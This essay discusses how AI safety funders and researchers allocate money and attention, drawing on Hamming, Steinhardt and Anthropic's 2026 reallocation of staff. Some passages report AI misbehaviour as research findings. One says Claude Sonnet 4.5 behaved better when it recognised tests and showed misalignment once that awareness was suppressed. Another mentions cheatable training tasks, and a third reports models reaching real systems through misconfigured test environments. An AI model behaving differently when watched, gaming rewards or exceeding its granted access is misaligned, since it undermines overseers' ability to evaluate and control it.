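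Canelakes reports that Anthropic gave $40 million in 2026 to Public First Action, which campaigns for AI safeguards. But a group that wants governments to ban more capable AI systems is unlikely to get support from a company that builds them. Greg Colbourn, who supports a ban, commented on Hazell's post that funding for campaigns for a ban is woefully inadequate, and he blamed funders' ties to Anthropic. But some grantmakers may simply think that these campaigns won't work.

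People who want donors to give sooner also argue that a dollar is worth much more in 2026 than in 2028, because politicians are still forming their positions on AI, and researchers and organisations take years to become useful. If very powerful AI arrives soon, later money may come too late to matter. In terms of the inequality above, they believe d is large. If money loses 30% of its value to the field each year, a dollar in 2028 does as much good as 49 cents in 2026.

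On the other hand, a donor who waits can invest the money and may find better projects to fund in two years. To offset a 30% annual loss from waiting, the investment must return about 43% a year. Shares in an AI company might do that, but they could also fall by half. A 10% loss would require a return of only 11%, so the case for giving soon depends mostly on when the donor expects the important decisions about AI to be made.

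Anthropic's staff can't do much about the delay, since many can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. One suggestion is a swap, in which a donor who has cash now but cares mainly about another cause gives to AI safety today, and an Anthropic employee promises to support that other cause later. This can bring the money forward by a year or more, but someone still has to find time to decide where it should go.

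## How safety researchers can allocate their attention

A safety researcher has little control over how quickly donors give, but she decides what to think about each week. Few studies are directly relevant to that decision. Most advice comes from successful researchers who describe what worked for them, and hardly anyone asks the people who did the same things and failed.

### Choosing a problem

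The best-known advice on choosing a problem is *You and Your Research* (Hamming, 1986), a talk by a mathematician who had spent 30 years at Bell Laboratories. Hamming said that a problem is important only if somebody has a reasonable way to attack it. Nobody at Bell Labs worked on time travel, even though it would have guaranteed a Nobel Prize, because nobody knew where to begin. He also thought that the average scientist spends almost all his time on problems he doesn't expect to matter.

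To avoid this, Hamming kept Friday afternoons, about a tenth of his working time, for large questions such as how computers would change science. He found that he had been spending his weeks on something other than what he believed was important. He also noticed that great scientists keep 10 to 20 important problems in mind, and drop everything else when a new idea suggests how to solve one. A researcher can keep such a list and still have a single top idea, since nobody is waiting for progress on the other problems.

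Hamming's best story about this habit is weaker evidence than it sounds. He asked the chemists he ate lunch with what the important problems in their field were and why they weren't working on them. Only Dave McCall took the question to heart. He soon became head of his department and later joined the National Academy of Engineering, while Hamming never heard of the others again. But McCall told Hamming that he hadn't changed his research, so perhaps people who think about such questions would do well anyway.

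In AI safety, new models can make a problem tractable within months. Some recent models recognise that they are being tested and behave better as a result, so researchers can now study a problem they could once only speculate about. A safety researcher should probably revisit her list of important problems more often than Hamming needed to.

Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, describes his approach in *How I Think About My Research Process* (2025) and later posts in the same series. He thinks people learn research taste mainly from feedback. A researcher can find out within hours or days whether she designed an experiment well, but may need months to find out whether the project was worth doing. He therefore advises juniors to rely on a mentor's choice of problem at first. He also advises them to predict the mentor's answer before asking a question, then look into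 any difference. This advice rests on his experience as a mentor, but it takes little effort to try.

### Work that agents may soon do

A researcher also has to ask whether agents could soon do the work. The experiments with agents suggest that it helps to consider whether she could write down today how to tell a good answer from a bad one. If she could, agents may well do most of the searching, and her own thought is more useful for deciding what to measure.

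In an Anthropic experiment, Claude looked for ways to reduce alignment failures, with encouraging results. But Anthropic studied only narrow failures and used evaluations as proxies for misbehaviour in real use. It also didn't test whether the improvements would survive a lot of further training on other tasks. Somebody still has to work out what a good measure would be, which seems to need sustained human thought for now.

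*Which questions can't we punt?*, an essay on AI strategy, argues that people should generally postpone whatever can wait, because they will have more and better AI labour later. Others apply the same argument to engineering, comparing a large software project to a space probe that a later, faster probe overtakes.

Suppose a project needs six months of thinking, which agents can't speed up, and six months of engineering, which will take only three months if it starts half a year from now. A researcher who does the engineering first finishes after 12 months, but if she does the thinking first, she finishes after nine. She gets the benefit of waiting without being idle if she can do most of the thinking before she sees any results. If she can't, she may learn enough from a small experiment to continue.

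Postponing a whole project is riskier. A result that arrives next autumn can't influence a decision made next spring. Some people also expect agents to speed up ordinary AI research well before safety research, because ordinary AI research has clearer measures of success. If they're right, a safety researcher who waits for capable agents may get them only after AI developers have used similar agents to build more dangerous systems.

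Long-term research can be worth starting even if the researcher won't have time to finish it, because AI agents might continue it in a few years. A comment on *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* points out that this only works if the agents pursue the research, which may depend on whoever directs them. So a researcher who is counting on agents to finish her work has to write for the people directing them as well as for her colleagues.

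All this advice about timing rests on forecasts and on a few small experiments with older models.

### Keeping an agenda or dropping it

The best evidence for persisting is the pivot penalty, which is the finding that scientists' work tends to have less impact the further they move from what they know. Hamming also thought that first-class work requires emotional commitment to a problem. The best evidence for switching comes from machine learning, where researchers who kept to their old topics after 2012 lost citations relative to those who moved.

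Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside AI models, changed direction in 2025 and explained why in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. The team had hoped to reverse-engineer neural networks almost completely. It spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, which are meant to break a model's internal activity into parts people can understand. The team judged its progress by how accurately these parts reproduced the original activity. The accuracy improved, but the team didn't know what the improvement meant for its real goal.

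They learned more when they tested the method on a concrete task. For example, they had expected classifiers built from these parts to handle unfamiliar data better, but this was mostly false. They then reduced their work on sparse autoencoders, though they still find them useful for discovering things in a model that nobody thought to look for.

Google DeepMind's team now aims to limit an exploratory project to about two weeks. At the end, the researchers look for a task that would test what they think they have learned, and move on if they can't find one. They also try the simplest methods first, and give Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5 as an example. The model showed no misalignment in existing tests because it recognised them as tests. When Anthropic's researchers partly suppressed this awareness by adjusting the model's internal activity, misaligned behaviour appeared at a rate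 of roughly 8%. The best adjustment came from comparing a single pair of prompts, and years of work on sparse autoencoders hadn't produced a better one.

A commenter on the team's post objected that much of the field no longer tries to solve misalignment, and saw this change as a further step in that direction. A two-week limit does favour problems that yield something in two weeks. The team says it can't rule out that more ambitious work would succeed with time, so the field probably needs a few people who ignore the team's advice.

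*Exploit or Explore?* studies a similar choice in structural biology laboratories, where each project aimed to find a molecule's three-dimensional shape. Its simulations suggest that these laboratories would have produced substantially less, and received fewer citations, if they had never explored. But the laboratories ran hundreds of thousands of similar projects and could easily tell when one had succeeded. A safety researcher may choose only a few agendas in her career, so she learns much less from each choice.

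Keeping the problem and changing the methods seems sensible for most safety researchers. The Google DeepMind team did roughly this, since its members still work with models' internals. Before starting, a researcher can also write down what result would make her stop and when she expects to have it. Hamming recommended changing fields about every seven years, and he stopped reading about error-correcting codes to force himself to move. In AI, seven years is probably too long to keep a method but may be about right for a problem.

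### Doing the doubtful step first

A researcher with a project can choose which part to do first. In *Research as a Stochastic Decision Process*, the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt discusses projects that succeed only if every part does. He used to start with the easy parts, find a fundamental obstacle when he reached the hard one, and have to throw away most of his work.

Suppose a project has two steps. One takes 10 days and has a 90% chance of success, and the other takes 3 days and has a 40% chance. If the researcher does the 10-day step first, she has a 90% chance of going on to the 3-day step, so the project takes 10 + 0.9 × 3 = 12.7 days on average. In the reverse order, it takes 3 + 0.4 × 10 = 7 days. The chance that both steps succeed is 36% either way, so if she keeps starting projects like this one, she completes one every 35 days on average in the first case and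 every 19 days in the second.

The general rule follows from the same calculation. Let one step take a days and succeed with probability p, and let the other take b days and succeed with probability q. Doing the first step first is better when

a + pb < b + qa

which rearranges to

(1 − p)/a > (1 − q)/b

Each side is a step's chance of failure divided by the days it takes, so the researcher should begin with the step that has the highest chance of failure per day. In the example, that chance is 1% per day for the long step and 20% for the short one. A long, tedious calculation can be hard but almost certain to work, so difficulty alone isn't a good guide.

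Steinhardt says that comparing average times becomes intractable with more steps, since ten steps can go in over three million orders. But the researcher can compare just two neighbouring steps at a time. Swapping them doesn't change her chance of reaching the pair or whatever comes after it, so she can use the same inequality to decide which to do first. Sorting all the steps by their chance of failure per day therefore gives the shortest average time.

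So far, the researcher learns that a step has failed only at the end of it. Steinhardt also considers failures that are equally likely to show up at any moment during a step. In his example, an easy task takes 30 minutes and has a 90% chance of success, while a hard one takes 4 hours and has a 40% chance.

| | Easy task first | Hard task first |
|---|---|---|
| Failure shows only at the end | 246 minutes | 252 minutes |
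| Failure can show at any time | 170 minutes | 169 minutes |

The best order changes, but choosing it saves only a few minutes here, while seeing a failure as soon as it happens saves more than an hour. Steinhardt therefore advises people to look for a quick way to test each step before carrying out any of them.

A test has to be fairly reliable to be worth the time it takes. In the two-step project, a one-day test that always reveals whether the 3-day step will fail cuts the average time from 7 days to 6.1. If the test reveals only half of the failures, the average rises to 7.1 days, so the researcher would do better to skip it.

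One of Steinhardt's tests is to cheat on one part of a system, by substituting something that does that part's job well, and see how well the rest could work. For example, a safety researcher who wants to build a lie detector for AI models could first label the lies by hand and check whether the safeguard that would use the detector prevents any harm. If the safeguard fails even with the hand labels, a better detector won't help.

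Agents can change which step is best to do first. When attention is scarce, the researcher should count the days of her own attention that each step takes, not how long it runs. If agents reduce the 10-day step to half a day of her time, both orders take 3.2 days of her attention on average. She might then let the agents start on that step while she works on the doubtful one.

The rule assumes that one failure ends the project, that unfinished work has no value, and that the researcher can estimate the chances. Steinhardt admits that people can't estimate them well, and sorts his own steps into rough groups. He also warns against giving up on an approach merely because it looks unpromising, and wants a solid argument that it can't work first. Failing quickly is useful only if the test is informative, unlike those the agents relied on in the NeurIPS experiment.

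The rule is mathematical, but the evidence that it helps researchers is Steinhardt's own experience. After more than a year of little progress, he began completing a project every four months on average, though he says other changes contributed too.

### Protecting focus, and who pays for it

One of Kuhn's three working rules for keeping a problem at the top of his mind is to work on only one task at a time. As a programmer, he did this even when he was stuck. If a partner company hadn't sent him the documentation he needed, he would stare at the ceiling until he got annoyed enough to work out how its software behaved. He spent less time programming but finished his most important projects sooner.

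When he became a manager and could no longer work on just one task, he kept only one obligation. He still helped with other projects, but only those he could forget about that day without anything bad happening. His third rule was to do chores only in one-hour slots a few times a week. He also preferred a phone call to a string of emails, because a call was more likely to settle the matter.

These rules shift some of the burden to other people. Kuhn would review a colleague's large code change only if the colleague could proceed without it, so someone else had to do the reviews that people were waiting for. If everyone on a safety team followed this rule, no large change that needed approval would get it. A phone call may settle a matter for the caller, but it interrupts the person who answers.

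The experiments on interruption only partly support Kuhn's rules. Alternating between projects delays the first result, but a researcher who just waits for an experiment to finish wastes time she could spend on a second project.

To estimate how much time a team loses when its lead protects her focus, suppose she answers questions only at fixed times, spread evenly over an eight-hour day. With one slot a day, a question waits four hours on average, and with n slots it waits 4/n hours. Five juniors each have one question a day, and they lose a quarter of the time they spend waiting, because they can usually do something else.

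| Slots per day | Average wait | Junior hours lost per day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 hours | 5 |
| 2 | 2 hours | 2.5 |
| 3 | 1 hour 20 minutes | 1.7 |
| 4 | 1 hour | 1.25 |

If each extra slot takes half an hour of the lead's concentration, the second is clearly worthwhile because it saves junior researchers 2.5 hours. The fourth takes just as much concentration but saves them less than half an hour. These numbers are invented, but they suggest that a lead should neither answer every message immediately nor leave them all until the evening.

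Hamming observed that scientists who worked with their office doors closed got more done in the short term, but ten years later they no longer quite knew which problems were worth working on. He said he couldn't prove that the closed doors were the cause. A researcher who closes the door in the morning and opens it in the afternoon would get some uninterrupted work done and keep some sense of which problems matter.

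Some urgent requests turn out not to be urgent. Hamming's boss once made him drop other work because a military visitor had to have an answer by Friday. Hamming delivered it late on Friday afternoon, then made his boss watch the visitor leave for the weekend without the answer. After that, his boss let him set his own deadlines.

### Research or mentoring

An hour of mentoring is worth more than an hour of research if it adds more to the junior's work than the mentor would have achieved alone. Suppose a second hour each week with a junior has a 1 in 20 chance of revealing that the junior is about to spend two weeks, or 80 hours, on something hopeless. That hour saves four junior hours on average. If a junior's hour produces half as much as the mentor's, the saving is worth two hours of the mentor's research. If a third hour has only a 1 in 80 chance of finding such a mistake, it is worth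 only half an hour of the mentor's research, and the mentor would achieve more by doing research instead.

Mentoring also trains people who can later supervise others. Two hours a week for two years comes to about 200 hours. If those hours raise a junior's chance of becoming an independent researcher by ten percentage points, and an independent researcher contributes 1,500 hours a year for five years, the expected gain is 750 hours. That would be an excellent return for a field short of mentors. But a researcher who expects the important decisions within two years should judge mentoring only by what it does for current projects.

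Expected demand for skills also affects what a mentor should teach. Most of the technical organisations that MATS Research interviewed mainly want people who can quickly run experiments on an existing agenda. They expect people who create new agendas to become more valuable within two years, though employers have no special ability to predict the job market. If they are right, an hour discussing why a question is worth asking may help a junior researcher more than an hour fixing her code.

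Hamming thought that people should choose between research and management by the size of what they want to achieve. His boss Hendrik Bode became a department head because he had a vision for mathematics at Bell Labs that he couldn't achieve alone. Hamming preferred work he could do by himself, so he avoided management. He advised against doing both, and Kuhn's first months as a manager who also programmed are an example of what can go wrong.

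### One researcher's week

A researcher with several years' experience might work 45 hours a week, supervise two juniors and run AI agents. She spends 9 hours on meetings and administration, 14 checking her agents' output, 6 following the news, 2 mentoring and only 14 on her own research. These numbers are invented, since nobody has measured the best way to divide a safety researcher's week. She can improve her own division by comparing what one more hour of each activity would give her, and moving time from the least valuable to the most valuable.

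Her agents produce seven items a week, and she needs two hours to check each one. A good item saves her six hours of work. Let p be the chance that an item is good, v the hours it saves if it is, and c the hours she needs to check it. Checking is worthwhile when

p × v > c

In her case, p has to be above one third. Suppose she takes a quick look at the seven items and judges that three meet this standard, while the other four have a 10% chance each. Checking those four would take eight hours and save her 2.4 hours on average. She should check the three and commission fewer next week, before a review queue builds up. This applies to work she can safely ignore. If somebody will rely on a result, she has to check it whatever the formula gives.

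She also has to notice when an agent does something dangerous, but she can't watch it all day. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI now has tools designed to alert its safety and security teams within 30 minutes of detecting worrying behaviour. The tools pause the activity if the teams can't resolve the alert in that time. An individual researcher can apply the same principle by setting her agents to stop when they need permission and stay stopped if she doesn't answer.

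About once every three months, she reads about a new model or a rival's result that saves her a 40-hour experiment. That saves her about three hours a week on average. If two hours of reading a week would catch nearly all such news, the other four mostly let her learn it a few days earlier. Hamming recommended reading to find out what the problems are, and thinking a problem through before looking at other people's answers.

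By the calculation above, she should give each junior a second hour. She also follows Hamming and keeps four hours on Fridays to decide what to work on. That leaves 20 hours for her own research, which she can divide into four five-hour mornings.

| Hours per week | Researcher now | Researcher after changes | Junior researcher | Team lead | Independent researcher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own research | 14 | 20 | 27 | 5 | 24 |
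| Mentoring or being mentored | 2 | 4 | 4 | 12 | 2 |
| Checking agents' work | 14 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 4 |
| Following the news | 6 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Choosing problems | 0 | 4 | 2 | 6 | 3 |
| Meetings, administration and funding | 9 | 9 | 5 | 14 | 10 |

A junior researcher should spend more of her week on research, and do some of it without agents so that she learns to recognise bad work. She spends two of her four mentoring hours with her mentor and the other two writing a summary of what she tried and what she expects the mentor to advise. She needs only an hour for the news, because her mentor can tell her what matters. Nanda advises checking every day whether the current task is still the most important one, and doing a longer review once a week. He separates these reviews from the work so that people don't keep doubting their plan while they carry it out.

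The team lead spends two hours with each of her six juniors, or 12 hours in total. On the same assumptions as before, those hours are worth more than her own research. She also spends longer choosing problems, because a bad choice now wastes six other people's time. Her five hours of hands-on work help keep her judgement up to date, but they shouldn't go to anything that other people are waiting for, or she will be in the position Kuhn was in when he first became a manager. On these numbers, she probably also shouldn't take on a seventh junior unless somebody else can take over part of her 14 hours of meetings and administration.

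An independent researcher who is short of funds may be limited more by money than by attention. If an application takes her 40 hours and has a 1 in 4 chance of winning $80,000, it brings in $20,000 on average, or $500 an hour, which is far more than she could earn or save in most other ways. But as Graham found, fundraising can occupy a person's mind long after the meetings end, so she might do better to write all her applications in one month than to spread them over the year, even if the total hours are the same. Since she has no supervisor, she can exchange feedback with another researcher for an hour or two a week. She can also choose questions that she can study with small, cheap models.

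### When to pay for attention

A researcher or her employer should pay to save an hour of her attention when doing so costs less than the hour is worth to them. As a rough guide, suppose she costs her employer $120,000 a year and does 20 hours of focused research a week for 46 weeks. Her employer is then paying about $130 for each focused hour, and would presumably be glad to get more at that price.

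If a researcher hires an assistant at $40 an hour to take over her administration, and only half of the time this frees becomes focused research, each focused hour costs her $80, which is still worth paying. The subscriptions in the Purdue experiment cost $800 a month, so to be worth buying they would have to free about six focused hours a month, after subtracting the time she spends checking the results. For the independent researcher, spending $800 also means her savings run out sooner, so she may have to do without the subscriptions.

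Paying for help works only if people use it. Hamming described the head of a computing centre who was proud of handling all his letters without his secretary's interference. The secretary told Hamming she couldn't help because she never saw the letters. Hamming thought someone who worked this way could get only as far as he could alone, and said this man never got any further.

If an employer controls the budget, a researcher may need to show how a shortage affects other people. When Hamming had too little computing capacity to help scientists in other areas, he told each of them to tell their own vice president that he needed more. After Hamming's vice president had heard this from many people, Hamming got the extra capacity. A team lead who has to turn down a good project for lack of a research manager could similarly ask the person who proposed it to explain the reason to their own manager.

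Hardly any studies have tested whether paying to save attention works in safety research, so these prices come from arithmetic and Hamming's stories. Someone could test the prices fairly cheaply by giving assistants to a random half of a group of researchers who want one.

### Moving whole teams at Anthropic

An organisation can redirect its existing staff's attention as well as hire more people. Anthropic reported on 31 August 2026, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, that it had moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. The effort began in early April, when its security team concluded that the company's exposure to attack was growing faster than its defences. Some researchers also switched from training new models to working on safeguards and security, and product teams paused most new features.

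If Anthropic had about 2,500 employees at the time, the engineers were 6% of its staff. If they all stayed for three months, the move took about 38 years of engineers' work, besides delaying features. Anthropic could have asked many more engineers to spend a few hours a week on security, but they would then have divided their attention between security and whatever else was on their minds. Having a smaller group focus on security fits Kuhn's rule of one obligation at a time. Anthropic also set strict conditions that each team had to meet before returning to its earlier work, so people knew when they could stop. Most teams had met the conditions by early summer.

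In the same month, Anthropic reduced new work because it lacked the capacity to review it all. It trains models partly on tasks that a program scores, and it was producing these tasks faster than it could check them. A person had to decide what to do about each problem that an automatic check flagged. Anthropic stopped all changes to the tasks in use for about a month while it rebuilt the system, and flagged more than 10% of them for problems such as broken tasks or ways to cheat. But extra alerts didn't always get careful attention, because some reviewers dismissed correct warnings as false alarms.

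The evidence that these changes worked is Anthropic's own account, which has no comparison group. The company says the security effort overlooked evaluations, particularly those run by outside organisations. In July it reported three incidents in which its models gained access to real computer systems because an outside organisation's test environment was misconfigured. A company that concentrates this many people on one problem should leave someone free to look for problems outside that effort.
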